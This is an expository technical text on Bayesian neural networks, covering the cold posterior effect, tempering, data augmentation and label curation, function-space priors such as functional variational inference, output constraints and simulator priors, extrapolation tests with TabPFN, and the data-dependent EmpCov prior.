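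Full tempering is equivalent to likelihood tempering with a different prior, because p(w) raised to the power 1/T is itself a prior once normalised. If the original prior is N(0, α²I), the new one is N(0, Tα²I). Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the choice between the two kinds of tempering therefore makes no practical difference if the modeller also searches over enough prior variances. The choice does matter when the prior is fixed. Likelihood tempering changes p(f_X|D), the distribution of the function's values at the training inputs, but not the conditional distribution p(f\*|f_X), whereas full tempering changes both.

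In a nonlinear network, this change of prior can favour different functions. Full tempering at T = 1/64 reduces a prior standard deviation of 8 to 1. In the Boolean experiments with tanh networks, the prior with standard deviation 8 was concentrated on complex functions, while the one with standard deviation 1 gave simple functions a reasonable share of the probability.

### Temperature and rival hypotheses

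Suppose two separate hypotheses fit the training data equally well and the prior odds are 2 to 1. Likelihood tempering leaves the odds at 2 to 1, because it only raises the likelihood ratio, which is 1, to a power. Full tempering at T = 0.1 also raises the prior odds to the tenth power, so they become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. The probability of the favoured hypothesis rises from 67% to 99.9%, even though the data do not favour it. If the prior odds are 3 to 1 for "classify by the background", full tempering raises them to 59,049 to 1, and the classifier is almost certain to mislabel the dog on the sofa.

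When solutions fill regions of weight space, full tempering can change which one has the most posterior mass. In an earlier example, one solution occupied an interval of width 0.01 with prior density 2, and another occupied an interval of width 0.1 with density 0.5. The wider one had 71% of the posterior. Full tempering at T = 0.1 raises the densities to the tenth power but doesn't change the widths, so the narrower solution then has about 105,000 times the mass of the wider one. The two have equal mass at T = 0.6. Cooling therefore weakens a prior's bias toward functions that fill a lot of weight space, which was the source of the bias toward simple functions in the Boolean experiments.

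Likelihood tempering preserves the odds between two solutions only when their training losses are exactly equal. In the earlier comparison at 1,000 examples, the posterior favoured a broad solution over one whose loss was lower by 0.01 per example. Likelihood tempering at T = 0.1 counts those examples as 10,000, and the posterior then strongly favours the solution with lower loss.

### The original experiments

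Wenzel and colleagues used stochastic-gradient sampling with the prior N(0, I) to test the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and predicted probabilities were both clearly better at temperatures below 0.1 than at 1, and even T = 0.0001 beat T = 1. On IMDB, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. In both tasks, the average over sampled networks at T = 1 did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

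They also reviewed earlier papers and found that many had used a low temperature, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that predicted well at T = 1.

A poor sampler might have caused the effect, so they built a test in which T = 1 had to be best on average. They generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, then sampled the posterior with HMC and their own method, which needs less computation. Both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size made little difference to the effect, which grew stronger in deeper and wider networks.

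They then tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature was far below 1 for each. This helps separate the two effects of full tempering. Starting from N(0, I), full tempering at T = 0.01 reduces the prior variance to 0.01 and multiplies the weight on the labels by 100. A prior variance of 0.01 at T = 1 did not bring the same improvement, so the smaller variance alone cannot have produced it.

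### Altered copies of the training images

Izmailov and colleagues could not find the effect in their large HMC study. On IMDB they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. They reran the image experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code and found that the result depended on data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two methods of rescaling the values inside the network.

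| Rescaling method | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Filter response normalisation | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch normalisation | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response normalisation | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

With augmentation, cooling added about 4 percentage points. Without it, cooling cost between 1.7 and 3.5 points.

The usual explanation is that the standard way of adding augmentation to a Bayesian network undercounts the data. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, credit Kapoor and colleagues with showing this in 2022. For example, suppose the sampler averages the log-likelihood over ten altered copies of each photograph, so that all ten count as one observation. If the ten copies contain as much information as three independent photographs, the averaged log-likelihood should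 be multiplied by three, which is what likelihood tempering at T = 1/3 does. This argument does not justify sharpening the prior.

Noci and colleagues say the right number is hard to choose because altered copies of one photograph are far from independent. They add that augmentation could instead be part of the prior, as a belief that flipping a picture doesn't change what it shows. The counting error also doesn't seem to fully explain the cold posterior effect. Marek and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues handled augmentation in a more principled way in 2022 and still found the effect.

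The evidence from IMDB is disputed. Wenzel and colleagues' experiment on this text dataset used no augmentation, so Noci and colleagues take it as evidence that the effect has causes other than augmentation. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

### Labels that everybody agrees on

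Aitchison offered another explanation in 2020, which Noci and colleagues describe in detail. The makers of image datasets discard pictures that people find ambiguous. Suppose S people label each picture independently and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the model gives label y the probability p(y|x, w) for one person, the probability that all of them choose it is

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

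This is likelihood tempering with T = 1/S. If five people label a picture and each calls it a cat with probability 0.9, it has a 59% chance of entering the dataset as a cat. If each person is equally likely to say "cat" or "dog", the chance is 3%.

The theory also answers the objection that tempering a classifier's likelihood leaves class probabilities that no longer add up to 1. At T = 1/2, two probabilities of 0.5 become 0.25 each, so half the probability is missing. In Aitchison's model, the missing half is the probability that two people disagree on a picture's label, in which case the picture is left out of the dataset.

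Noci and colleagues tested this with networks instead of people. They trained a network on part of the data, drew S independent labels from it for each remaining picture, and kept only the pictures on which all S labels agreed. Selecting the training pictures this way did not produce a cold posterior effect, probably because an ordinary test set still contains ambiguous pictures, for which extra confidence is a mistake. The effect appeared when they selected the test pictures the same way.

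Results on real datasets support the theory less well. The makers of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both filtered their images. Yet Noci and colleagues found that T = 1 was close to the best temperature for both datasets without data augmentation.

A more general version of the idea does not depend on labellers. Noci and colleagues report that Adlam and colleagues showed the effect in Gaussian process regression when the assumed noise variance is too high. The posterior has an exact formula there, so a faulty sampler cannot be the cause. If the modeller assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true value is 0.1, likelihood tempering at T = 0.1 gives exactly the correct model.

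### Small samples and the prior

Noci and colleagues also looked for an effect of the prior itself. A bad prior should do the most harm in small samples, where the likelihood has the least influence. They trained the ResNet-20 without augmentation on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, with the same number of training updates for each size. The cold posterior effect, which had been absent on the full dataset, appeared on the subsets and was stronger on the smaller ones. Aitchison's theory doesn't predict this, because a random subset went through the same filtering as the full dataset.

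They repeated the experiment with two overlapping clusters of points in the plane, for which the best boundary is a straight line. A network with one hidden layer can represent that line, but the effect still appeared and was stronger in smaller samples. With 32 points, the boundary between the classes looked simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1. Noci and colleagues suspect that Gaussian priors give too much weight to complicated functions, and call for a test on real problems.

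Unconstrained weights may explain part of this, since they are probably why MAP beat HMC on very small samples of MNIST. Cooling the whole posterior narrows the spread along unconstrained directions, so it could help for the same reason. Noci and colleagues tempered the whole posterior, so their results do not show whether the improvement came from narrowing that spread or from fitting the labels more closely.

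If the prior causes the cold posterior effect, a better prior should remove it. Fortuin and colleagues tested this in 2021, in work summarised by Noci and colleagues. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors, which give very large weights more probability than a Gaussian does, improved predictions and reduced the effect. In convolutional networks, the same priors could remove the effect but improved predictions less. Priors that correlated the weights improved predictions in convolutional networks without reducing the effect. So good predictions at T = 1 and a weak cold posterior effect do not always occur together.

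Noci and colleagues conclude that augmentation, filtered labels and the prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, and they don't expect a simple fix. According to Marek and colleagues, in each case the ordinary posterior fits the training labels too loosely. They cite a result by Zhang and colleagues that the ordinary posterior underfits wherever a cold posterior effect occurs. This shared feature does not show which cause is responsible. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still presents the cause as unsettled, and cites work in which the effect depends on the architecture and in which augmentation does not explain it in every model.

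### A prior that favours confidence

If the problem is that networks are not confident enough about the training labels, the modeller could try to build more confidence into the prior and leave the temperature at 1, but a Gaussian prior doesn't allow this. Marek and colleagues varied the scale of a Gaussian prior for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Networks drawn from a wide prior were very confident, unlike those from a narrow prior, but after training, the posteriors at T = 1 had low confidence at every scale. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when the prior confidence was about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

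A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density directly to the predicted class probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K:

$$\log p(\hat{y}) = (\alpha - 1) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \hat{y}_k + \text{constant}$$

In this formula α is a concentration parameter, not a standard deviation, and values below 1 favour confident predictions. With two classes and α = 0.5, the prediction (0.99, 0.01) has about five times the density of (0.5, 0.5). Kapoor and colleagues proposed using this density as a prior for a network.

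However, the density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Marek and colleagues prove that when the formula is used as a density over weights, which can be arbitrarily large, neither the prior nor the posterior has a finite integral. Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem with an approximation that performed about as well as a cold posterior, but Marek and colleagues show that this approximation also changes the likelihood. They instead cap the density, a method they call DirClip. With the ordinary likelihood at T = 1, DirClip nearly matched a cold posterior.

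They also construct a "confidence prior" that, combined with the ordinary likelihood, approaches a tempered likelihood as the temperature falls. The prior has so many local peaks that sampling from it is practically impossible, so its value is theoretical. It shows that a very cold likelihood approximates a model with a legitimate prior.

These priors reward confidence at the training inputs, so they change very little about unconstrained predictions. Suppose the modeller multiplies a weight prior by some function g of the training outputs f_X. The new joint prior is proportional to

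$$g(f_X)\, p(f_X)\, p(f^* \mid f_X)$$

and dividing by the new prior for f_X cancels g, leaving p(f\*|f_X) unchanged. A confidence prior of this kind can make a network certain that its training photographs show cats and dogs. For given training outputs, its beliefs about the dog on the sofa are exactly those of the original Gaussian prior.

### Cooling as a correction for the approximation

Recent work has found that mean-field inference can cause the effect even when the prior and likelihood are correct. Odgers and colleagues show that in linear regression, full tempering multiplies the variance of the mean-field approximation by T and leaves its mean unchanged. Mean-field inference is too uncertain about familiar inputs, so a temperature below 1 brings its predictions closer to those of the exact posterior. It is usually too certain about unfamiliar inputs, so a temperature above 1 works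 better for them.

In the two-feature model with ten labels, mean-field inference gave a variance of 0.18 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the exact values were 0.10 and 2. Matching the exact variance requires a temperature of T = 0.52 at the first input and T = 11 at the second. A modeller who chose the temperature by testing on inputs like those in training would make the unconstrained prediction at (1, −1) even more overconfident.

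Zhang and Randrianarisoa study a more severe failure of mean-field inference, in which the approximation for very wide networks reverts to the prior regardless of the data. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they derive how fast the likelihood temperature T must fall with the width M to prevent this. The predictive mean responds to the data when T shrinks as 1/√M, but the variance responds only when T shrinks as 1/M. With suitable constants, the first rate can match the mean to its value under the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, and the second can match the variance, but no schedule of this kind matches both. At the 1/M rate, which earlier papers had recommended, the mean equals the least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. The analysis assumes that the training inputs vary in every direction, so it does not cover directions that the data leave unconstrained.

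### What familiar test data can measure

Nearly all experiments on the cause of the cold posterior effect measure predictive performance on test data from the same source as the training data. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering makes no difference to this performance. The two-feature model shows how tempering can stop mattering at one input and still matter at another. After n labels at (1, 1), full tempering gives a variance of about T/n at that input, which becomes negligible at any fixed temperature as n grows. At (1, −1) the variance is 2T, however many labels there are.

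So a good score on familiar data may support a low temperature, but it cannot support the confidence that full tempering adds to unconstrained predictions, because likelihood tempering could produce almost the same score without adding that confidence. It therefore matters which kind of tempering researchers used in published results, even when the choice barely affects the scores.

*Priors Matter* applies Bayesian networks to deep Q-learning, where the inputs keep changing as a program learns by trial and error how much reward each action will bring. In simplified Atari games, with five temperatures and 50 runs at each, lower temperatures went with better play. This suggests that such a program need not suffer from false confidence, even though it starts with few observations and relies on its uncertainty when deciding what to try. But the program also collects new data as it plays, which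 can correct wrong predictions in a way that a fixed training set cannot.

### Cold posteriors on corrupted images

The most direct evidence comes from shifted inputs. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap between HMC and an ordinarily trained network on noisy MNIST digits, but changing the scale of the prior at a temperature of 1 did not. They expected cooling to make HMC much more robust on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs too.

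In their follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at T = 0.01 on a wide range of corruptions. On MNIST, cooling helped with some kinds of noise, hurt when they changed the brightness or drew stripes across the digits, and made no significant difference on average. On CIFAR-10, it again helped with noise but helped only marginally overall. They also tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with two prior variances in the fully connected MNIST network. The two lower temperatures helped with Gaussian noise, but none of the three helped much with other corruptions.

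The improvement on noise matches the algebra's prediction. Noise varies along directions that the training images leave unconstrained, and T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of the weights along those directions by a factor of ten. But these experiments tempered the whole posterior, which also makes each sampled network fit the training labels more closely. Izmailov and colleagues had earlier attributed HMC's trouble with noise to its loose fit. Tempering only the likelihood would help separate the two explanations, because it would tighten the fit while leaving the unconstrained weights as random as before.

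The harm from changes in brightness is harder to explain. Cooling should move HMC towards the MAP solution, which was much more accurate than HMC on digits with altered brightness. Perhaps ordinary training finds different solutions from those HMC reaches at low temperatures.

None of these corruptions tests which of two features a network relies on when both predicted the training labels. In the two-feature model with equal prior variances, the animal and the background contribute equally to the prediction at every temperature, under either kind of tempering.

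## Priors stated directly over functions

Modellers often have opinions about what a network should do with new inputs. They may know that a quantity repeats every day, or that a shoulder cannot turn past a certain angle. There is no obvious way to translate this knowledge about outputs into variances for a million weights, and changing the temperature or rewarding confident outputs does not let a modeller state it either.

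A Gaussian process's kernel defines a prior directly over functions. But the exact formulas are slow to compute on large datasets, because ten times as many examples need about a thousand times as much computation. So researchers have looked for ways to state a prior over functions and still predict with a neural network.

### Making a weight prior imitate a Gaussian process

One approach keeps the weight prior but tunes it until its functions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, trace it to Flam-Shepherd and colleagues in 2017 and especially to Tran and colleagues in 2022. The tuning takes place before the network sees any labels:

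1. Choose a Gaussian process and a finite set of inputs.
2. Draw many random networks from the weight prior and many functions from the Gaussian process, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Measure the distance between the two collections of values.
4. Adjust the weight prior to reduce the distance, and repeat with new inputs.

Sendera and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the squared distance is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

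Adjusting the variances of the weights may not be enough to match a chosen prior over functions. In a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, the prior variance of the output has the form A + Bx², whatever the weight variances. A squared-exponential process has constant variance, so matching it exactly would require B = 0, which makes every function in the network's prior constant.

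Tran and colleagues addressed this with deep networks and much more complicated distributions over the weights, which makes the posterior harder to sample. Sendera and colleagues instead used a single wide hidden layer with independent Gaussian weights, and learned the activation function along with the variances. Learning both matched the target much better than learning the variances alone, while learning only the activation generally matched it poorly. They report that this simpler network equalled or outperformed Tran and colleagues' method. The problems were small, with 1 or 16 input variables in the main comparison.

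### Comparing functions at a finite set of inputs

Another approach does without a weight prior. Ordinary variational inference adjusts a distribution q over weights so that it fits the labels while staying close to the weight prior. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, measure closeness between functions instead. They maximise

$$E_q[\log p(D \mid f)] - \text{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$$

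where q is the distribution over functions that the network produces and p is the chosen function-space prior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the ratio of q to p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

A function has infinitely many values, so nobody can compute this divergence directly. Sun and colleagues prove that it equals the supremum, or least upper bound, of the divergences at all finite sets of inputs, called measurement sets. In practice, the measurement set at each training step combines a batch of training inputs with random inputs from the region where the modeller wants predictions. The method runs many random draws of the network on these inputs, estimates how the divergence changes with q, and adjusts q.

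The extra inputs are essential. If X stands for the training inputs and M for the other measurement points, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\text{KL}[q(f_X, f_M) \,\|\, p(f_X, f_M)] = \text{KL}[q(f_X) \,\|\, p(f_X)] + E_q\big[\text{KL}[q(f_M \mid f_X) \,\|\, p(f_M \mid f_X)]\big]$$

Only the last term contains the prior's conditional distribution, which determines predictions the data do not constrain. Without points outside the training set, that term vanishes, and q can extrapolate in any way without penalty.

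Sun and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they first searched for the measurement set with the largest penalty, as their theorem suggests. The resulting networks generalised poorly. They suggest that the points found this way probably lie close to the training data, where the labels have moved q furthest from the prior. They got better results by sampling measurement points at random from the whole region of interest.

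They also fitted networks of several sizes to 20 points from the curve y = x³. The predictions changed drastically with network size under weight priors, but were consistent for the larger networks under a function-space prior, because adding units did not change that prior.

### Why the divergence can be infinite

The KL divergence is infinite if q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under p. For example, every function the one-weight network f(x) = wx can produce satisfies f(2) = 2f(1). Under a squared-exponential process, f(2) − 2f(1) has a Gaussian distribution with variance 2.57, so it equals zero with probability zero, and the divergence is already infinite at these two measurement points.

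A network with k weights has the same problem once there are more than k suitable measurement points, because its outputs then lie on a surface with zero volume. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the divergence between nearly any network with finitely many weights and a non-degenerate Gaussian process is infinite. A process is non-degenerate if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs at which no function value is an exact combination of the others. They also prove the result for two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths, provided the distributions over their weights have densities.

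In practice, measurement sets usually contain far fewer points than the network has weights, so the computed penalty is finite. But adding a point never reduces the divergence, and it grows without limit as suitable points are added. The number of points therefore helps determine how strongly the prior influences the fit relative to the data, although that number doesn't represent anything the modeller believes.

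Burt and colleagues tested the approximation on linear models, where the divergence is finite and the exact posterior is known. Every version that used finite sets overfitted somewhat, as expected if such sets understate the penalty. The version that drew a new set at each step came closest to the exact posterior.

Later work removes the infinity in several ways. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner et al., 2023) uses the same network architecture for the prior and the approximate posterior. The divergence between their distributions over functions then cannot exceed the divergence between their distributions over weights, which is finite. However, the prior must be one that some distribution over this network's weights can produce, which rules out a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel.

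Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks*, allow Gaussian process priors by changing the divergence. To illustrate the general idea of regularising it, suppose we add independent noise of variance γ to f(2) − 2f(1) under both distributions in the one-weight network. The divergence for this quantity is then 2.3 with γ = 0.01 and 4.6 with γ = 0.0001. It is finite, but the strength of the penalty depends on the modeller's choice of γ.

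Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, avoid the function-space divergence altogether. They keep the ordinary weight prior and add a penalty on the network's outputs **f** at typically 20 to 50 measurement points:

$$\frac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{f}$$

This penalty is the negative log-density of a zero-mean Gaussian process, apart from a constant. With a squared-exponential kernel and two points one length scale apart, the penalty is 0.62 for outputs (1, 1) and 2.54 for (1, −1). At full strength, it reduces the probability of (1, −1) relative to (1, 1) to about a seventh of what it was under the weight prior. Lee and colleagues report more accurate and better calibrated forecasts of ships' movements, but they chose the penalty's strength by performance on validation data.

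### Asking for doubt near the data

Sometimes a modeller has no opinion about the right answer for unfamiliar inputs and only wants the network to be uncertain there. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add random noise to each training input x to get a perturbed input x̃, and minimise

$$-E_q[\log p(y \mid x, w)] + \text{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) \,\|\, q(f(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

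The second term penalises the network unless its outputs at x̃ are spread as widely as the Gaussian N(μ, σ²). Hafner and colleagues set μ to the original label, so the average prediction should stay correct while the uncertainty rises.

They hypothesise that requiring uncertainty close to the training data is enough, because the uncertainty will spread outwards from there. In a one-dimensional task with training data in two separate bands, an ordinary variational network was overconfident outside the bands, and adding the new term corrected this.

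Whether the uncertainty spreads must depend on the architecture. The networks of radial basis units discussed earlier became less uncertain far from the origin. In a bias-free ReLU network with one input, every function is a straight line through the origin for positive inputs, so a network that is certain about the value at 1 must also be certain about the value at 1.5.

The type of noise also matters. Random changes to the pixels of a photograph of a dog outdoors make it grainy but never produce a dog on a sofa, so the penalty does not apply to the prediction for that case, which the cat and dog photographs left open.

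### Ruling outputs in or out

Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019), in *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, let the modeller specify where the function should or should not go. They multiply the weight prior by a factor g that is large when the network respects the constraints C:

$$p_C(w) \propto p(w)\, g(w \mid C)$$

For a positive constraint, where the output at x should be close to y, g can be a Gaussian density centred on y. This is the same formula as the likelihood of a label y with Gaussian noise, so the constraint has the same effect as adding an invented training example.

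For example, suppose the modeller adds a constraint to the two-feature model with equal prior variances: the output at (1, 0) should be 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The model now classifies by the animal, because the constraint acts like the photograph missing from the training data.

Yang and colleagues tried this on intensive-care records, where the network had to predict whether staff would treat a patient for low blood pressure. The constraint required it to predict treatment whenever the mean pressure was below 65. When they removed all training examples below 65, the constraint cut the share of test predictions that broke the rule from 11.7% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy. When they kept those examples, the share fell only from 13.2% to 12.6%, because the labels outweighed the constraint.

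Yang and colleagues also predicted people's shoulder movements, excluding joint angles outside the observed range. The probability of an impossible position fell from 18.4% to practically zero. However, the typical error rose by about two thirds and the log-likelihood on test data fell from 101 to −684, although they describe the predictive performance as similar.

### Simulators and synthetic datasets as priors

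Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, build a prior over functions from the roughly accurate simulators that engineers often have. For a pendulum, they draw a mass and length from plausible ranges and run the equations of motion, which gives one random function. They then add a draw from a Gaussian process to represent effects the simulator leaves out, such as friction. The modeller chooses the size and length scale of that process to reflect how wrong they think the simulator could be.

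In a simple demonstration, they fitted networks to two points from a sinusoidal function. With a Gaussian process prior, the predictions were good near the two points but inaccurate and very uncertain elsewhere. With a prior made of random sinusoids, the predictions were accurate and confident throughout. That confidence is justified only if the true function is of the kind the simulator generates, as it was here.

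They then used crude simulators as priors to predict the output of detailed ones. For gene expression, greenhouse climate and a racing car, the crude simulator worked about as well without the added Gaussian process, which allows for the simulator's errors. For the pendulum it worked worse without it, so a simulator prior with no allowance for error can be too restrictive.

In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) put the prior into a separate network. They train this network to reproduce random draws from a Gaussian process, freeze its weights, and add a second network that learns from the real data. In their synthetic tests, this prior hardly improved predictions for single inputs compared with simpler random networks, but it improved joint predictions for several inputs. Joint predictions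 depend on how the prior links function values at different inputs, and so do predictions where the training data do not constrain the network.

Hollmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained TabPFN, a network for tabular data, on a huge number of synthetic datasets. During pretraining, the network receives part of a synthetic dataset, D, and predicts a missing label y\* for an input x\*. The average of −log q(y\*|x\*, D) over the synthetic datasets is lowest when the network's predictive distribution q equals the posterior predictive, with the program that generates the datasets as the prior. A user then gives the network a new dataset as input without changing any weights.

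For example, suppose a generator draws its tables from the earlier Boolean prior that mixed constant functions with uniformly random ones. A network trained on these tables would learn to assign about 99% probability to another 0 after seeing seven outputs of 0, without representing the prior explicitly. This argument assumes that the network has learned its training task well, and it gives no guarantee for datasets that the generator would almost never produce.

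### Extrapolating a sine wave

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN with an ordinary neural network. The training data were noiseless values of sin x between −π and π, and the test inputs ran from π to 3π. Each model received either the raw input x or the two features sin x and cos x. The errors are percentages of the function's average size.

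| Model | Input | Error, −π to π | Error, π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3 | 155.9 |
| Neural network | sin x, cos x | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2 | 226.2 |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The features work because sine and cosine repeat every 2π. The inputs 0.5 and 2π + 0.5 have the same features, so the models make the same prediction for both, and extrapolation becomes interpolation. With these features, the prior gives zero probability to every function that does not repeat every 2π, which makes f\* completely dependent on f_X.

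This helps only if the true function repeats. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial for sin x stays within 0.007 of the sine over the whole training interval, but at 2π it equals 11.9, while the sine is 0. The models with sine and cosine features had an error of 99.8% on the test interval when measured against the polynomial.

Aguilar and colleagues used a similar test to examine the prior of TimesFM, a network pretrained to continue time series. When they gave it values of the polynomial, its forecast differed from the sine by 9.5% and from the polynomial by 99.8%. Pretraining had evidently made sine-like continuations far more probable.

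Good features also help only if the model can use them. In one example, the training data are noisy samples of y = x² with x between 1 and 2, and the test inputs go up to 10. Taking logarithms of both variables turns the curve into a straight line. Using these logarithms, linear regression had an error of 3.2% and TabPFN had an error of 85.4%, because the logarithms of the test inputs still lie outside the training range and TabPFN does not extrapolate.

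Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what training data can reveal. Suppose two candidate functions have a root-mean-square difference of at most ε over the training inputs, and there are n labels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any test that uses only these data, the probability of choosing correctly is, for at least one of the candidates, no more than

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\, \varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

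where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is 52% for 100 labels and 69% for 10,000. So when noise dominates, neither training error nor validation on held-out data from the same interval can reliably separate the candidates. With a million labels, the bound is so close to 100% that it no longer rules anything out. If ε is exactly zero, as in the two-feature model, it stays at 50% for any number of labels.

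The sine experiment has no noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. They tested selection there directly in 300 trials, choosing among sine and cosine features, raw inputs and two polynomials. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, selected the sine and cosine features in 81% of trials. Validation on a new kind of data, points just outside the training interval where the candidates' predictions differ, selected them in every trial.

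A partly correct assumption can give a lower or higher error than no assumption. In a problem with several periodic inputs, the error outside the training range was 0.008 with the correct frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 with raw inputs. Inside the range, the wrong frequency had a slightly lower error than the correct one. In another problem, with four inputs that acted jointly, applying the correct features to only some of them gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs.

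### Beyond the measurement points

D'Angelo and Henning argue that methods that match or enforce a function-space prior have a general limitation, which is that the modeller must choose in advance the inputs on which the prior should hold. They liken this to training a network on unfamiliar inputs to make it uncertain about them. One of their examples is the ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues, which constructs a prior over weights so that the network's functions follow a given Gaussian process within a chosen region.

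A prior tuned to match a target over one region can be far from it outside that region. Suppose the ReLU prior with variance A + Bx² is tuned to a target variance of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, giving A = 0.9 and B = 0.3. Its variance is then fairly close to the target within the region, between 0.9 and 1.2, but reaches 30.9 at x = 10. Tanh networks fail differently. Each unit levels off, so every function becomes flat far enough from the origin, whereas draws from a squared-exponential process keep varying.

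If the modeller has tuned a weight prior or multiplied it by a penalty, that weight prior and the architecture determine how the functions continue outside the region. Sun and colleagues' method has no weight prior, so the continuation depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training.

A constraint at one input can still affect distant predictions if the architecture links them. The two-feature model's functions are linear, so the single constraint at (1, 0) settled all of its predictions. Under a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, the same constraint would affect only predictions at nearby inputs.

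Sine and cosine features avoid the coverage problem because they make every function periodic, whatever the weights. An exact Gaussian process also applies its kernel at every input. But these priors hold even for inputs the modeller never considered, so if the true function is not periodic, a periodic prior is wrong over the whole number line.

Measurement points cannot cover all possible images. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images. The modeller has to choose which kinds of image to include, and the prior has to carry useful information about their labels. Adding photographs of dogs indoors to the measurement set is not enough by itself, because a squared-exponential kernel on pixels correlates a dog on a sofa most strongly with training photographs that have similar pixels, which could well show cats on sofas.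 To favour the right label, the modeller needs a kernel that gives the animal more weight than the background, or has to supply the label as a constraint.

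## Priors built from data

Few modellers could write down a kernel that gives the animal in a photograph more weight than the background, but it might be possible to compute one from data. A data-dependent prior can use the training inputs, the training labels or other datasets. These sources contain very different amounts of information about the predictions that the training data leave unconstrained.

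### A prior scaled to the training inputs

HMC did badly on noisy digits because the weights kept the prior's full spread along directions in which the training images hardly varied. Izmailov and colleagues designed the EmpCov prior (short for empirical covariance) to be narrow along exactly those directions. For n training inputs with mean zero, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

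and the first-layer weights into each hidden unit have the prior

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here α sets the overall scale, and the small constant ε keeps the variance above zero in every direction. The other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

Suppose every training input has the same projection c onto some direction p. Then

$$\Sigma p = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \,(x_i^\top p) = \frac{c}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = 0$$

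because the inputs average to zero, so the prior variance along p is only ε. Along any principal component of the inputs, the prior variance is ασ² + ε, where σ² is the variance of the inputs along that component. The posterior along p still equals the prior, but this prior allows only small weights. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the image patches.

In the two-feature model, suppose the two equal features have variance 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.01. The difference w₁ − w₂ then has a prior variance of 0.02, compared with 2 under independent N(0, 1) priors. Once the labels establish that w₁ + w₂ = 1, the prediction at (1, 0) has mean 0.5 and variance 0.005. Under the independent priors, the mean was also 0.5, but the variance was 0.5. EmpCov therefore makes the Bayesian average behave much like the MAP solution, with very little uncertainty about weighting the animal and the background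 equally.

With the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, from 90.7% to 96.5%. It made little difference to accuracy on images with fog or altered brightness, and slightly reduced accuracy on images with stripes.

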